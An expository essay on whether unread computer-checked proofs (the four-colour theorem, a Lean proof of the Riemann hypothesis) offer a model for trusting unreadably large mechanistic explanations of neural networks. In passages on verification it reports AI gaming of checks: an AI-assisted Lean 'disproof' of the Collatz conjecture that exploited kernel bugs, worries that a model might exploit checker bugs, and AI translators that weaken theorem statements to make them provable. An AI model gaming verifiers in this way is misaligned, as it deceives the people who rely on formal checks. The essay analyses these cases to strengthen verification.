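# Where the analogy between unsurveyable proofs and unreadable explanations of neural networks breaks

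## Proofs too long to read and explanations of networks too large to read

A mathematical proof is a sequence of steps from accepted assumptions to a conclusion, with each step following from earlier ones by a rule. For most of history, a proof was accepted when competent people read it and found no gap. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem using a computation that no person could read through. Mathematicians have since accepted some proofs of this kind.

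Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and what they compute, face a seemingly similar problem. They have worked out some behaviours of small networks in detail, but an explanation of everything a large network does might have billions of parts, too many for anyone to read. If mathematicians can trust a proof that nobody has read, perhaps people could trust such an explanation on similar grounds, but that depends on what made the unread proof trustworthy.

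### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat sheet so that no two regions with a common border match. Francis Guthrie noticed the pattern in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof stood for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. The later, correct proofs keep Kempe's plan, which Wilson (2016) lays out step by step in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*.

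If some map needs five colours, then there is a smallest such map, and every smaller map needs at most four. The proof requires a list of configurations (small clusters of regions) with two properties. The list must be *unavoidable*, meaning that every map contains at least one configuration on it. Each configuration must be *reducible*, meaning that any four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to the configuration, after some swapping of colours if necessary. Given such a list, the smallest map that needs five colours contains one of the configurations, the rest of the map can be coloured with four, and that colouring extends to the whole map. The map therefore needs only four colours, which is a contradiction.

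The four entries on Kempe's list were regions with two, three, four and five sides. Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of regions, borders and meeting points, guarantees that every map contains at least one of them, once the map is adjusted so that exactly three regions meet at each point. A three-sided region is easy to colour because its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves the fourth free. A four-sided region may have neighbours in all four colours, but Kempe showed that exchanging two colours throughout a connected patch of the map always frees one. His mistake was to make two exchanges at once for the five-sided region, because one exchange can spoil the other.

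The repair was to replace the lone pentagon with larger clusters. Paul Wernicke took a first step in 1904 by showing that any map whose regions all have at least five sides contains either two touching pentagons or a pentagon touching a hexagon. His proof is short enough to give in full. Give each region with *k* sides a charge of 6 − *k*. Euler's formula implies that the charges add up to 12. Suppose the map contains neither cluster, so that every neighbour of a pentagon has seven or more sides, and move a fifth of a unit from each pentagon to each of its five neighbours. Pentagons drop from 1 to 0, and hexagons stay at 0. A heptagon starts at −1 and would need six pentagons around it to rise above 0, but then two of those pentagons would touch. Octagons and larger regions start too low to rise above 0, even if all their neighbours are pentagons. So no region has a positive charge, yet the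 total is still 12, which is impossible.

Mathematicians call this method discharging. A patient reader can check Wernicke's use of it in a few minutes.

His list was unavoidable, but its clusters were too small to be reducible. E. F. Moore later constructed a map showing that any list with both properties must include a configuration surrounded by a ring of at least twelve regions, and the work of checking a configuration grows quickly with the size of its ring. George Birkhoff had shown in 1913 that a diamond of four pentagons, with a ring of six, is reducible. He had to check 31 essentially different colourings of the ring, of which sixteen extend to the diamond directly and the other fifteen do so after colour swaps. A ring of twelve has 22,144 such colourings, and a ring of fourteen has 199,291.

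Appel and Haken's published list had 1,482 configurations, with ring sizes of up to fourteen. Their programs, written partly with the graduate student John Koch, used about 1,200 hours of computer time. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the output for one of the harder configurations by hand would take one person about five years of 40-hour weeks.

The part done without a computer was also hard to work through. The discharging used 487 rules and required investigating about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand. Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of working and found some 800 mistakes, most of them typos. When Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the proof in the 1990s, they gave up after a week and constructed their own, with 633 configurations and 32 rules. According to Wilson, they worried more about the hand-made discharging argument than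 about the computer. They used a computer for both halves of their own proof because they thought it was less likely than a tired person to make mistakes in a long case analysis.

Nobody has since cut the list to a size people could manage. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, prove a stronger statement, which yields a faster way of colouring maps, but they need more than 8,200 configurations. They remark that no human needs to look at the configurations, but they want people to read the argument around the computation, including the program code, which they have published so that sceptics can run it.

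### What it means to survey a proof

A proof is *surveyable* if a competent person can read it through and check it as a whole. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made surveyability central to the debate in 1979. He held that proofs are convincing, surveyable, and possible to write out in a formal language. He thought the four-colour proof was convincing and could be written out formally but was not surveyable, and he concluded that it rests partly on an experiment.

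Tymoczko used the word loosely, though. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, point out that by "surveying" he sometimes meant taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes going through it step by step. To clarify the term, they borrow a distinction from O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is *locally* surveyable if a person can check every step, and *globally* surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps, if they are all correct, suffice for the theorem. The four-colour proof is partly unsurveyable in the local sense, since no person can go through all the colourings. But it is globally surveyable, because anyone who has followed the argument about the smallest five-colour map knows what the computer had to establish and why that would be enough.

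Paul Teller, replying to Tymoczko in 1980, thought the worry confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A student who cannot follow a good mathematician's complicated argument has no reason to call it a different sort of thing from an easy one. Likewise, Teller argued, a proof that no mathematician can follow may still be a proof in the old sense, and a doubt about whether somebody made a mistake is a doubt about whether the proof is correct. This seems right, but it leaves open the harder question of how anyone could come to know that an unread proof is correct. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, complained in 2008 that running the same code several times gives only weak evidence, because repetition does not expose a programmer's error. He had instead put the entire argument through a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written in its language, and finished in 2005.

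The mathematician Ian Stewart raised an objection that better checking would not answer, which is that the proof gives no reason *why* the theorem is true. An unavoidable list of reducible configurations exists, and its existence looks like a monstrous coincidence. Half a century later, Gregory Barber's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) still uses the theorem as a prime example of a solved problem that leaves mathematicians dissatisfied. This complaint complicates the analogy with neural networks, because there the unread object is supposed to be an explanation.

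### What an account of a network consists of

Once training has ended, a neural network is a fixed function: numbers go in, and other numbers come out. Its *weights*, also called parameters, determine which function it is. Here is a very small one. It takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, and has three internal units:

- *a* = max(0, *x* − *y*)
- *b* = max(0, *y* − *x*)
- *c* = max(0, *x* + *y* − 10)

The output is *a* + *b* + 0.1*c*. The multipliers and the −10 are the weights, and the values that *a*, *b* and *c* take on a given input are the *activations*. A language model works in the same general way but is far larger. It turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of units and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

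Someone who has the file of weights can inspect every part of such a network, but they have no description of what the parts do, because the training process set the weights rather than an engineer. A *mechanistic account* provides that description. For the toy network, one sentence is enough: *a* and *b* together compute the distance between the two numbers, and *c* adds a small surplus when their sum exceeds 10.

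*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps in reverse engineering a network: break it into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. In real networks, even the first step is difficult because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look instead for *features*, which are roughly the properties of an input that the network represents internally. A feature may be represented by a pattern across many neurons. Nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of a feature. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher hypothesises to produce a given behaviour.

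The explanation of how a network works can be surprising. Researchers analyzed a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, and found that it used a version of the Fourier transform, a tool for decomposing waves. They understood the method only in retrospect.

To find features in larger models, researchers often train a *replacement network*, a more readable network that stands in for part of the original. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce the activations at one layer through a much larger set of units, called latents, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent will match one feature. A transcoder is similar but is trained to produce the activations of the next layer, so it imitates a step of the computation. Both are separate from the original model and may imitate it badly.

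### How faithful is the account?

*Faithfulness* is how closely a mechanistic account matches what the network computes. Researchers usually test a circuit's faithfulness by *ablation*, which means removing or overwriting part of the computation and seeing what changes. If the circuit produces a behaviour, that behaviour should persist when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

Suppose someone proposes that *a* and *b* are the whole circuit in the toy network, because all it does is measure distance. Ablate *c* by setting it to zero and compare the outputs:

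| Input (*x*, *y*) | Full network | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 8, 3 | 5.1 | 5 |
| 9, 7 | 2.6 | 2 |

The proposed circuit is exactly right on the first input, nearly right on the next and off by almost a quarter on the last. If the tests had used only numbers up to 5, *c* would never have become active and the circuit would have scored perfectly. Researchers often ablate a part by setting it to its average value instead of zero. The average of *c* over these three inputs is about 2.33, which adds about 0.23 to every output, so the circuit would then be wrong on the first input too. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the inputs and the ablation method as well as the circuit.

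For replacement networks, the corresponding measure is *reconstruction error*. Researchers run the original model, swap the true activations at some layer for the replacement's version, and measure how much worse the model performs. The drop in performance can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4. The patched model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Another group found that the performance of GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, fell by 10% with autoencoders trained on text from one specific task and by 40% with autoencoders trained on the full range of text.

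Researchers can always make the replacement match the original model by adding an "error node" that carries whatever the replacement missed, but the explanation still doesn't cover that part.

### Why a complete account may be unreadable

The more respectable way to reduce the error is to use more latents, which makes the explanation longer. Sharkey and colleagues note that these dictionaries of latents typically have more parameters than the original model has at the same layer. In the limit, the method would assign one latent to every item of data, and the explanation would be little better than a list of cases.

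Even well short of that limit, an explanation can be too large for a person to read. Spending one minute on each of the 16 million latents in the GPT-4 experiment would take about 133 working years. The reader would then have a list of parts but no account of how they interact, and the patched model would still be much worse than the real one.

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), he considered one small behaviour of GPT-3, its tendency to use the words "happy" and "smile" together. He wrote that one might hope to specify an explanation of this using at most 175 billion parameters, as many as the model itself has. Reading that many at one per second, without stopping, would take about 5,500 years.

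The figure of 175 billion was a ceiling Christiano hoped for, not a measurement. He added that the general claim behind it, that explanations are smaller than the models they explain, "isn't quite plausible". His counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple fixed rules. Perhaps 200 bits are enough to state the rules, but the explanation of some regularity on the grid may depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, so an explanation can be larger than the system it explains.

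Christiano was also not troubled that people could not read the result. He wanted explanations that a computer could find and check against a formal definition, and he thought that requiring humans to be able to understand them would set a significantly higher bar. An *unread account* is an explanation of this kind that is used without anyone having read it.

### The analogy as an argument

Put side by side, the two cases suggest a short argument:

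1. Mathematicians rightly accept some proofs that no person has read.
2. Unread accounts of neural networks are like those proofs in the respects that make accepting them right.
3. So people may rightly accept some unread accounts of neural networks.

Stuart Shanker disputed the first premise in 1987, arguing that Appel and Haken had found an empirical solution to a problem and had not proved a theorem. But later evidence supports the premise. Wilson reports that nobody has found a significant error in their proof, later teams have proved the same theorem using different lists of configurations, and Gonthier's version met the objection about unchecked code.

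The argument then depends mostly on the second premise. Mathematicians trust the four-colour proof even though it is too long to read, because of other things about it, and an unread explanation of a network would need those things or adequate substitutes for them. The premise therefore needs more support than the fact that both objects are enormous and a computer handles both.

The analogy might fail for three reasons. A theorem states exactly what its proof must show before anyone starts checking it, but researchers have not agreed on what an explanation of a network must show. Each step of a proof is either valid or invalid, whereas an explanation matches its network only to some degree. Finally, the four-colour theorem is a claim about all possible maps, while an explanation of a trained network seems to be a claim about a particular object in the world, which researchers have to support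 with experiments.

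## How a proof that nobody has read comes to be trusted

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He published it without an accompanying paper, as about 17 million lines of source code for the proof assistant Lean, in 175,187 files. A day later the communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

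The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs and encodes how the primes are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every other zero has real part ½, and thousands of published results assume he was right.

People could follow the argument for the four-colour theorem and left only the case checking to a machine. But Maier (2026) reported in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the claimed proof from end to end. A prose version that Alpöge drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it.

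### Why reading would not have been enough

The main problem with having people read all 17 million lines is that they would miss errors, not that it would take too long. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 working years, so a team of 24 could finish in a year.

Suppose each line has a 1 in 10 million chance of containing an error that its reader misses. The chance that all 17 million lines are free of such errors is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^17,000,000, or about 0.18, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 0.82. To bring that below 1%, the readers would have to miss no more than one error in every 1.7 billion lines. The 1 in 10 million figure is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real readers and writers do much worse. Appel and Haken's 700 pages of working, for example, had more than one mistake per page.

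Ordinary mathematics can tolerate errors in proofs because most are harmless. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, objects that the new proof gives people no insight, but grants that human proofs are often incomplete and fairly often contain small mistakes. A mathematician who understands the idea of a proof can usually repair a small mistake. When nobody understands the idea, a reader who finds a gap cannot easily tell whether it is minor or makes the proof fail.

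### What the kernel does with one inference

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* does this checking. It receives a finished proof and a statement, works out what the proof proves, and compares the result with the statement.

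The easiest case is a proof that 1 + 1 = 2. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that Lean's kernel evaluates both sides and accepts the proof because the results are identical.

Most steps apply an earlier theorem. Suppose the kernel has already accepted that for every natural number *n*, if *n* is even then *n*² is even. Someone now wants to show that 6² is even, and supplies that theorem, the number 6 and a proof *h* that 6 is even. The kernel does the following:

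1. It substitutes 6 for *n*, which gives "if 6 is even, then 6² is even".
2. It works out what *h* proves.
3. It compares that with the condition "6 is even", calculating if necessary. A proof that 2 + 4 is even would also match.
4. If the two match, it accepts the whole expression as a proof that 6² is even. If not, it reports an error.

If *h* proved that 8 is even, the kernel would reject the step, even though 6 is even and the conclusion is true. The kernel's check does not depend on how plausible a claim looks.

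People, AI models and helper programs called tactics search for proofs. They can use any method because the kernel, which does no searching itself, checks what they produce. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes this division of work, in which the tactic engine proposes a proof and the kernel accepts or rejects it. The Riemann proof required nearly 1.5 million of these checks, each of a whole definition or theorem, and many of those contain a large number of single inferences.

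### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formalised mathematics, published a procedure for judging claims that Lean has checked a proof. OpenAI had just released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard argued that such code is an important signal, but that people must ask four questions before relying on it, above all when an AI wrote it. They must ask whether the Lean statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers each question in turn.

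**The statement.** Alpöge did not write his own version of the hypothesis. He used one that was already in Mathlib and that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. In ordinary notation it reads:

> For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

Natural numbers start from 0 in Lean, so the second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and the other easy zeros. The condition *s* ≠ 1 excludes the one point where the zeta function goes to infinity. A mathematician can check this line in about a minute, although they also have to read or trust Mathlib's definition of ζ. No program can do this check for them. Buzzard found Lean code that did not state the main theorem of the paper it came with, and a kernel would accept such code.

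Compiling the code means having Lean turn the source files into complete proofs and check them. This can be hard with a proof this large. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its earlier Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and got the same output file. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of his own checks. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he recorded no compilation errors and confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, so nobody had tampered with the library's definitions.

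Successful compilation does not establish that a proof is valid. Two months earlier, the security firm Trail of Bits had published a nonsensical argument for Fermat's Last Theorem that received Lean's usual check marks. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) attributes this to a fault outside the kernel, in how Lean handled pieces of text. The fault was present in Lean 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof.

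A file can display a familiar theorem while other code in the project changes what the symbols mean. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and contains the theorem's statement with a placeholder for the proof. Two independent tools then compared the challenge with what Alpöge's code had proved. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, such a comparison covers the statement's wording and every definition it depends on.

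The same manual explains how to detect a missing proof. Lean treats any gap as an extra axiom, and a user can print the list of axioms behind a theorem. Alpöge's archive has five headline theorems: the Riemann hypothesis and four statements about its generalised form. Sutherland found that they depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One is the axiom of choice, which mathematicians use routinely.

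**Validity.** The last check does not use Alpöge's code at all. Lean can export a finished proof as an inert file, in this case about 62 gigabytes, which contains no instructions that could interfere with a checker. Several people have written their own kernels for Lean, and volunteers ran them on the proof:

| Kernel | Written in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | accepted all 175,187 files, one by one |
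| nanoda | Rust | accepted the export in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Lean | accepted all files, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit |
| con-leche | Lean | accepted the export in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| con-ron | Rust | accepted the export |

Older versions of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. The official kernel is also very slow on a single file of this size. The joint statement of 21 November lists it among the checkers of the export, but Maier reports that it was still running the next morning. If that run is required, the certification came slightly early, though the same kernel had by then accepted every file separately.

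This unresolved point soon mattered less. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran the full comparison on it with the five kernels in the table and a hardened variant of Lean's own kernel, and all six accepted it after five hours. People might one day read this shorter proof, and at the illustrative rate of one missed error in 10 million lines, they would have less than a 1% chance of missing an error.

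### How the chain has failed

The Collatz conjecture says that every whole number *N* eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly replace it with *N*/2 when it is even and 3*N* + 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda both wrongly accepted it.

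Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the failure within a week in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). It involved two unrelated bugs. The one in Lean's kernel concerned *inductive types*, which are kinds of object defined by listing the ways to build them. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of a natural number. In a *nested* inductive type, the new objects occur inside another construction, as in a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To process such a definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary one. If the surrounding construction took an argument that its own building rules never used, the auxiliary definition omitted that argument, and the kernel never checked it. A malformed expression there could make the kernel accept a proof of False, Lean's standard false statement. Any claim can be proved from False, including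 the claim that the Collatz conjecture is wrong.

Nanoda did check the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, but it failed to check a name in expressions that pick one component out of a larger structure. Kumar's proof put such an expression in the place that Lean's kernel skipped. Nanoda's bug had been public and fixed for a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean, so an up-to-date copy of Nanoda would have caught the fraud. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of Nanoda's bug. Mario Carneiro's Lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because he had carried over that part of the kernel's design.

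On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan cut the disproof down to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the notice for the corrected version, warns that the bug could have caused even the recommended comparison procedure to accept an invalid proof. The developers later added the exploit to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests checkers on valid and invalid proofs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found further mistakes, which the developers also fixed.

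Alpöge's proof came four months later and used a corrected version of Lean. Still, the episode showed that agreement between two checkers can be weaker evidence than it seems. A false proof would rarely trigger bugs in both checkers by accident, but a person looking for bugs, or an AI good at finding them, can deliberately construct one that does.

### Do independent checkers help?

Lawrence Paulson, a long-time developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thought that Lean's designers had drawn the wrong lesson. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written two days after the fix, Paulson (2026) pointed out that Lean uses a great deal of memory to store every proof in full so that other programs can recheck it. He compared this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare does not work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had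 detected an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel.

An older alternative to storing proofs is a programming language designed by Robin Milner, in which only the kernel's rules can create an object of type "theorem". The rest of the program can call those rules in any order but cannot create a theorem without them, so the program doesn't need to keep the proof.

Paulson also complained about the size of Lean's kernel, which includes nested inductive types because Lean's logic treats them as basic. Isabelle instead constructs them, laboriously, from a few simple principles. A mistake in that construction lies outside the kernel, so it cannot make the system accept a contradiction. Paulson admitted that Isabelle has had bugs too, and he recommended two smaller systems, HOL Light and HOL4, to anyone who cares most about soundness.

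De Moura replied, in effect, that the Collatz trick needed two distinct bugs in two programs, and that users with current versions of both would have been safe. He also rejected the suggestion that Lean stop users from sending unusual definitions straight to the kernel, because an attacker could still write the compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject a bad proof by itself, in its own process, and stored proofs make that separation possible.

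The evidence since July favours de Moura on the value of a second checker. Nanoda caught all the additional kernel bugs that Selsam found. These bugs were found in a deliberate search and were not false theorems that somebody had believed, so Paulson's historical claim may still be strictly true. But there seems little reason to wait for a false theorem before valuing the checker that would catch it. Milner's method also gives less protection when a proof's author may be hostile and the proof runs in the same program as the kernel.

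Paulson seems to be right about size, and Lean's developers, who now partly agree with him, are simplifying the kernel's logic. One of them, Joachim Breitner, wrote a tool very close to what Paulson had asked for. It can construct any Lean inductive type from five basic ones, with proofs that the construction behaves correctly.

### Checkers that come with proofs

Breitner's larger project was a checker that could be shown never to accept a false proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the project as urgent because AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and some people worried that an AI asked for a difficult proof might look for a bug to exploit instead. Breitner had not seen a model do this unprompted.

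His first attempt was a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it went. That would have produced a separate guarantee for every proof, but the extra work made the checker too slow. The alternative was to prove just once that the checking program is sound. Lean 4.35.0, released in October 2026, included two kernels of this kind.

The first, con-leche, is written in Lean. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof establishes that whatever con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory. Roughly, one can interpret each Lean statement as a set and each proof of it as a member of that set. False corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz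 disproof. It also answers the worry that Lean's logic might be inconsistent even if every kernel implemented it perfectly.

A correct program can still give a wrong answer if there is a bug in the compiler, which translates it into machine instructions, or the runtime, which supports it while it runs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. Lean and Rust have different compilers and runtimes, so a bug would have to occur in both to fool both kernels in the same way, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

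The proof about con-leche still assumes, without proof, that the set theory behind it is consistent. An assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. It is fairly mild for mathematicians, who rely on set theory anyway. Hales cites a 1997 result in which Benjamin Werner translated ordinary set theory into a logic like Lean's, and a version of that logic back into set theory with some additional axioms about very large sets.

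The assurance is also slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty soundness proof through. Users still depend on the comparison tool, the sandbox that contains untrusted code while it compiles, and the hardware. The Lean Language Reference adds that one bug could affect every checker at once, and that a person could have misread the statement.

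These assumptions are unrelated to prime numbers and are the same for every theorem checked in Lean. Thousands of other proofs therefore test them too, and an attacker has to defeat them in public.

### What carries the trust

Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything fishy in the Riemann proof was "approximately zero". Five features of how people checked the proof make it reasonable for someone who has not read it to agree with him.

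1. People can read the statement. It is one line long, it depends on definitions that experts had examined, and it was fixed before the proof existed.
2. The verdict is an exact yes or no. A checker sometimes declines to answer, but it never reports that a proof is 98% valid.
3. The steps combine without loss. The archive contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. If each follows strictly from earlier ones, the last follows from the axioms as strictly as the first, and the length of the chain costs only computing time.
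4. The check does not depend on who produced the proof. Alpöge had not mastered large parts of the argument, and his employer had an interest in the result, but a kernel gives the same verdict on the same file whoever wrote it. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the test.
5. Later discoveries elsewhere do not undo the verdict. No new fact about primes can turn a valid deduction into an invalid one. Someone might discover a bug in a checker, as happened with Collatz, but then the file is still there, and a repaired checker can go through it again.

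## What a theorem states and what an account of a network is supposed to show

A kernel can check that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to supply the statement. For the Riemann hypothesis this was easy, because experts had vetted the one-line version in Mathlib before anyone had a proof. Other theorems are much harder to state in Lean, and both people and AI models make mistakes in stating them. Someone who wants to verify an account of a neural network first has to decide what the statement should be.

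### Theorems with the wrong statement

The Xena Project post with Buzzard's four questions contains a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In ordinary notation it reads:

> For all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be well formed.

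Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would discover this mistake, since no proof of the false version would compile. But trying to prove a theorem doesn't reveal a mistake that makes it easier. If the author had excluded zero but written "*n* is a multiple of 4" instead of "*n* ≥ 3", for example, Lean would accept a proof, because Fermat proved that case in the seventeenth century.

An AI that translates theorems and their proofs into Lean can change a theorem in many ways that make it easier to prove. The instructions for such an AI in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) describe this as the number one failure. They forbid the AI to replace a claim with a weaker corollary, to build the conclusion into a definition, or to choose definitions that nothing satisfies, because any claim is true of every member of an empty set. If the faithful statement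 is too hard to prove, the AI must leave the proof unfinished and flag it.

Skill at proving theorems does not guarantee skill at stating them. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Compilation* that the usual benchmarks give a model a fixed formal statement to prove, whereas a translator has to write the statement.

Some statements are also long. Stating the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in algebraic geometry, requires concepts that Mathlib does not yet define. According to the Xena Project, a proposed Lean statement of the conjecture, with no proof, depends on more than 10,000 lines of additional code.

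The classification of finite simple groups raises the same difficulty for a theorem with a proof. It lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no general family. The AI company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof whose statement depends on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. At ten seconds a line, a person could read them in about two working days. But Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thought by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it. The proof is good evidence against an error that would make the classification false, such as a definition that leaves a real group off the list, but much weaker evidence against an error that would make the classification easier to prove.

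Sometimes the Lean code is correct but concerns a different theorem. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counted around 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main result. One of those papers has a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code verified the proof of the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with verified code could easily have assumed that it did.

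### A proved theorem and an unproved argument

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. One is to take a correct Lean statement and a written proof and produce any Lean proof of the statement. The other is to translate a whole text faithfully, including its definitions and reasoning. An AI can complete the first, easier task without preserving any of the written argument.

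They demonstrated this with the small theorem that if *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, then *p*(*x*) ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a proof based on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at *x* = 0, while *p*(0) is 1. The model had instructions to write this argument in Lean, but it found the correct factorisation, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and used that to write a valid proof. Lean's approval shows that the theorem is true, even though the proof the model was given is wrong.

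The same gap appears in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of one function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. For a later estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues say that the code therefore does not verify the paper's argument, and that the written proof needs the same expert scrutiny as any other. They accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they do not claim that the paper contains an error.

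Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can ignore this. It matters more for neural networks, because an account of a network is more like the written argument than the theorem. The account is a claim that the network produces its outputs *in a particular way*. A checker that silently substituted a different way, as GPT-6 Astra did with the cubic, would not have checked the account.

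### Can a computer check the translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could guarantee faithful translation in general. A textbook might define *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers, then set *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remark that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an *n* exists.

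The equation *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* = 0 has a solution for every *n*, namely *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0, so there is no smallest *n* without one, and *r* is undefined. A natural Lean translation still compiles. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so the code sets *n* to 0 and *r* to 1, and Lean verifies a statement that is not in the textbook.

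Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for equations with nine or more unknowns besides *n*, no algorithm can decide in every case whether *n* exists. Even an algorithm that could solve the halting problem, determining whether any given program will eventually stop, could not do this. So no translator can always respond with either a faithful translation or a correct refusal.

The theorem is about an infinite family of definitions, and it applies equally to a person following any fixed procedure. A translator could still handle most ordinary mathematics correctly and admit uncertainty about the rest. It could also add the assumption that such an *n* exists to the Lean statement and leave the reader to decide whether that is a fair reading of the textbook.

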